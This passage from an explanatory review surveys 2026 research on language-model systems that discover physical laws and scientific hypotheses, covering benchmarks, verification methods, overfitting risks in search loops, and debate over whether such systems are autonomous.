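| GPT-5-mini | 53.1% | 48.1% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 40.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 18.9% | 0.7% |

A tool for running Python code more than tripled GPT-4.1's score but lowered the score of every model that had reached 40% without it. GPT-5's drop is small enough to be chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's is not. Zheng and colleagues suggest that weaker models need the tool for arithmetic, whereas stronger ones use it to fit functions and then settle for a formula that fits fairly well. GPT-5-mini used about 69% of its code for fitting. With the tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer phrases such as "what if", and its average output per task fell from about 32,000 tokens to 18,000. The researchers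 acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational, but the pattern resembles the anchoring seen in other loops.

These scores also come from noise-free measurements. Even at the lowest noise level tested, 0.0001, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 12–16%.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines why models fail on these tasks. In 243 runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 25% contained claims that the model's own data did not support. In 16%, the model identified conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis. The paper's remedy, EpiCompass, maintains a tree of hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, samples four candidates at every proposal step, and makes the model review the whole tree before submitting an answer.

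The two error rates fell to 20% and 9.5%, and symbolic accuracy rose from 46.6% to 60.9%. With two other models, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 53.0% and from 66.5% to 72.1%. According to an ablation, generating several candidates and choosing among them accounts for about half of the first accuracy gain, so better bookkeeping was only part of the improvement.

### Exploring without a task

A NewtonBench prompt specifies the quantity to explain and the inputs the model can vary. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves that out too. The October study places a model in a simulated glass room with balls and boxes, and asks it to explore freely and report what it learns. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one physical law differs from the ordinary one, but the prompt doesn't mention this. In one scene, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another,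 a force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten units of time.

The model has up to 100 turns. It can push, throw and hold objects, and it can design instruments, such as a pendulum to test whether gravity is tilted. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then judges whether the final report is correct and whether it is supported, and a discovery must be both. The report is correct if it identifies the altered law, including the objects it affects and what triggers it. The report is supported if the recorded experiments justify every claim it makes.

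GPT-6 Astra made 16.7% of the possible discoveries, and the other eleven models made none. The percentages imply three runs per scene, so GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 7 of 42 runs. Of its 42 reports, 41 were supported but only 8 were correct. In one scene, for example, it showed that the red balls it tested attracted each other but did not establish how the force depended on distance.

Claude Opus 5 identified the right law in 7 runs, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra, but none of its reports passed the support test, which a report fails if it contains even one unjustified claim. None of the other ten models identified the law in more than three runs. The gap between 16.7% and zero therefore reflects differences in both what models find and how carefully they report their evidence.

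The scene with ordinary physics tests whether models report false discoveries. Across the twelve models, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports on this scene for false or unsupported claims. DeepSeek-Flash, for instance, concluded that a decorative grey tile had low friction because a ball rolled further on it. The ball was already moving when it was pushed each time, so its starting speed could explain the difference. None of GPT-6 Astra's reports on this scene failed.

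Sometimes a model saw an anomaly but didn't investigate it. In the scene with the northward force, GPT-6 Astra was holding a blue ball when it saw the red one start moving again, and it postponed its planned collision test to find out why. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

But choosing the question was not the main obstacle for GPT-6 Astra. When Yang and colleagues told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue for each scene, it made 12 discoveries instead of 7 but still missed 30. Removing its ability to build instruments reduced its discoveries from 7 to 2. Each change is five runs, so chance could explain some of it.

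### When every candidate has the same gap

After noticing an anomaly, a system still needs a form of equation that can express the law behind it. If it chooses experiments for which its candidate hypotheses predict different results, it may never find a mechanism that all of them leave out, as the example of acidity in the enzyme tests showed.

*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses a change to an equation's form together with an experiment that would show whether the change is necessary. It picks the change from a fixed list that includes saturation, an external force, dependence on past states and a hidden variable. In one example, a straight line and a curve that levels off were nearly indistinguishable in the range measured so far, so the system ran an experiment 2.6 times beyond the edge of that range, where the straight line failed.

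The evidence against the current form is a ratio:

E = (probability that the alternative gave the results in advance) / (highest probability that the current form gives them with one set of constants)

Requiring one set of constants for all experiments is essential. For the falling object, the form kv fits each of the five measurements perfectly if k can be 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in turn, and fails only when k must be the same for all of them. When Ma and colleagues let their system refit the constants for each experiment while choosing what to test, the share of laws it recovered exactly fell from 89.5% to 70.5%.

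The system rejects its jth form when E reaches j(j + 1)/α, where α is the accepted risk of ever rejecting a correct form. With α = 5%, the thresholds are 40 for the first form, 120 for the second and 240 for the third. This limit on the risk holds however often the system checks E, which matters in a loop that checks after every experiment.

On 400 simulated systems, with at most 32 experiments each, the method recovered 89.5% of the laws. A version that tested the current form in the same way but chose changes and experiments separately recovered 79.5%, LLM-AutoSciLab 76%, and LLM-ACES 74%. However, Ma and colleagues had trained their method on 2,000 similar simulated systems. Without this training, it recovered 78.8%, about the same as the best alternative.

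The method can add only hypotheses that its list of changes allows. In 200 further tests where the true mechanism was not on the list, the system correctly reported that the list was insufficient 88% of the time and wrongly endorsed a law 5.5% of the time. A scientist could use such a warning but would still have to supply the missing idea.

SCOPE is a system that keeps explanations separate from equations. After an experiment, each of its language-model agents can revise its mechanism, its relevant variables and its family of equations. Hu and colleagues tested SCOPE on ClosureBench, a set of 60 tasks in which the main equations of a physical system are known but one relation within them is missing, such as the rate at which heat passes between two materials. The agents choose conditions such as the inlet velocity, and the fluid simulator OpenFOAM calculates the local temperatures and flow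 speeds, which the agents can't set directly.

Every method starts with 1,000 observations. Interactive systems can run up to 30 more simulations, which yield up to 3,000 further observations, while fixed-data methods get 3,000 from randomly chosen conditions. The table shows the share of runs in which the final equation was accurate to within 1%, as a range across three language models.

| Method | Within the original range | Outside it |
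|---|---|---|
| PySR, fixed data (no language model) | 14% | 12% |
| SR-Scientist, fixed data | 22–26% | 17–22% |
| ReAct, a simple agent that chooses experiments | 24–28% | 19–23% |
| SCOPE | 34–42% | 25–38% |

The simple agent did only slightly better than SR-Scientist, so choosing experiments is not enough to explain SCOPE's lead. Variety among the explanations seems to account for much of it. When Hu and colleagues made all the agents follow the same conjecture, with the same budget and model, the score fell from 42% to 34%.

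Better equations did not guarantee reliable conclusions, since SCOPE's own evidence fully supported only 57–68% of the checkable statements in its reports. People had also done part of the discovery already by locating the gap in the theory and naming the quantities that could fill it.

### A growth law from a microscope

Physical experiments are rarer than simulated ones. *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments* (Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a thin ferroelectric film. A voltage can reverse the electric polarisation inside such a film. The tip of a microscope applied a pulse of 1 to 10 volts for 0.01 to 10 seconds, and software measured the radius r of the reversed region.

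PySR, not the language model Gemini, generated the candidate formulas from the measurements. Gemini scored each formula from 0 to 10 for physical plausibility. Another program then chose five more pulses based on where the highest-scoring formula had large or uncertain residuals. Ten such rounds increased the dataset from 5 measurements to 55.

At the end, PySR's own rule for balancing accuracy against simplicity selected r = 0.0067V, where V is the voltage. Gemini gave that formula a score of 2 and preferred this one, with a score of 8:

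r = V(0.00079 ln t + 0.0078)

Here t is the length of the pulse. At a fixed voltage, lengthening the pulse from 0.01 to 10 seconds makes this radius 2.3 times as large, whereas the equation PySR selected predicts no change.

The instructions given to Gemini strongly influenced this ranking. The researchers told it to give at most 2 points to any formula that left out either voltage or time. They also gave it a GPT-written summary of known growth laws, which included logarithmic growth. An earlier experiment on a different ferroelectric had already favoured a law logarithmic in time. The system therefore recovered a known kind of law with new constants, using variables, ranges and operators that people had chosen.

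Slautin and colleagues also checked the formulas selected in each round against later measurements. On average, Gemini's choices predicted those measurements about as well as the formulas with the lowest fitting error. The software had picked the later pulses partly because Gemini's formula fitted badly there, which may have made the test harder for Gemini's choices.

### How a loop can fit noise

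Checks on later data are necessary because a search that tests enough candidates will find some that fit by luck. Suppose ten measurements are noise, each equally likely to fall above or below the average. A candidate whose predictions are random gets all ten right with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. By the best-of-N formula, there is a 62% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent candidates will get all ten right. Someone who sees only that candidate could easily mistake its lucky fit for a real pattern.

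Feedback makes overfitting faster. Suppose the evaluator reports how many of the ten predictions were right, and the proposer changes one prediction at a time, keeping each change that raises the score. It will reach a perfect score within 11 tests, one for the first candidate and one for each change, compared with about 1,024 on average for independent sampling. The proposer can't adjust a short formula's predictions one by one, but it nearly can with a long formula that has many constants. Zenil and colleagues warn that automated science can easily overfit in this way without human input, and they suggest simplicity and randomness as safeguards.

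One remedy is to hold back some data. The winning candidate has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of also predicting ten held-out measurements. This protection disappears if the proposer receives the held-out scores, because the loop could then fit all 20 measurements after 21 tests. Using those scores to choose among the candidates also weakens the protection, even if the proposer never receives them.

The other remedy is to run a new experiment. If a system settles on one formula first, five new measurements reduce the chance that the formula passes by luck to 1/32, or 3%. Without new data, all 1,000 candidates are tested on the same measurements, and it takes 15 measurements to reduce the chance that any candidate passes by luck to 3%. But a system that keeps experimenting until its chosen formula passes raises the chance of a lucky success again, unless it uses a test that allows for repeated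 checks, as Ma and colleagues do.

*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) describes an automated loop that searched for structure inside a neural network trained on cell data. The loop dropped several lines of inquiry that had weak effects or failed on held-out data, then tested the main remaining one on external data that did not overlap with the original.

To judge such results, readers need to know how many attempts came before them. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems, most of them for computational research. Although 83% had released their code, only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

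### What a check costs

In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof without any measurement. *NOVA* (2026) calls this effectively perfect verification, relative to the formal statement of the theorem. Because a wrong proof can't pass by luck, a system can write thousands of attempts and keep any that pass. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates depending on how easily they can validate results. It cites mathematics, where AI has advanced from olympiad questions to open research problems, including Millennium Prize problems.

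A proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but only measurements can test whether kv + cv² is the drag on a real ball. Scoring a formula on existing data takes almost no effort, so equation discovery seems easy until the system needs new data.

In biology, each test can take months and still give an unclear result. Suppose that one of 1,000 hypotheses is right, and that a three-month test always passes the right one but also passes 5% of the wrong ones. The first round leaves about 50 wrong hypotheses, the second leaves two or three, and the third usually leaves none. A laboratory that could run all the tests in a round at once would need nine months for the three rounds, while one that could run only ten at a time would need 25 years for the first round.

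Good first proposals are more valuable when tests are expensive. If the right hypothesis is among 100 candidates rather than 1,000, the first round of tests takes two and a half years. Expensive tests also give people a reason to keep choosing the experiments themselves. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) proposes that the AI review hypotheses as results arrive and record which result bears on which hypothesis, while scientists decide which experiments to pursue.

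### Whether current systems count as autonomous

Claims that such systems are autonomous predate language models. Ding and colleagues write that a "Robot Scientist" closed the loop from hypothesis to experiment in yeast genetics in 2004, and that by 2009 its successor, Adam, had become the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* reports that several more recent AI systems have produced findings that laboratories confirmed.

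Human scientists also seldom choose every part of their research themselves. A doctoral student may receive the topic, the instrument and the standard of proof from a supervisor and still get credit for the discovery. By the same reasoning, a model that finds an altered law in NewtonBench by running its own experiments has independently made a small discovery.

Sceptics reply that a system can run a loop without checking its claims. Ding and colleagues classed nine of their 24 systems as closed-loop. Seven of these only re-ran steps mechanically, and the evidence for an eighth was only its designers' own account. The ninth had an externally validated check inside its loop, but it predates language-model agents. These counts are approximate, because the two people who classified the systems agreed less often about autonomy than about which files a project had released. Other critics cited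 in the survey think current agents are capable assistants but are not built for autonomous discovery, partly because their choice of problems is biased and they lack practical laboratory knowledge.

A student can also decide that the topic is badly posed or that a variable is missing. The microscope system could not have found that temperature matters, no matter how many pulses it applied, because temperature was not one of its inputs.

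The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the work a system must do to count as a discoverer, so both can accept the same experimental results. Current systems sometimes discover laws without further help once people have defined the problem, mostly in simulations. If the system must also find the problem, the best evidence here is GPT-6 Astra's 7 successes in 42 runs, and even those depended on a judge with access to the hidden law. A system investigating nature has no such judge, so it must determine for itself when it has enough evidence. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help GPT-6 Astra, which stopped after about 40 turns either way, sometimes with questions still open.
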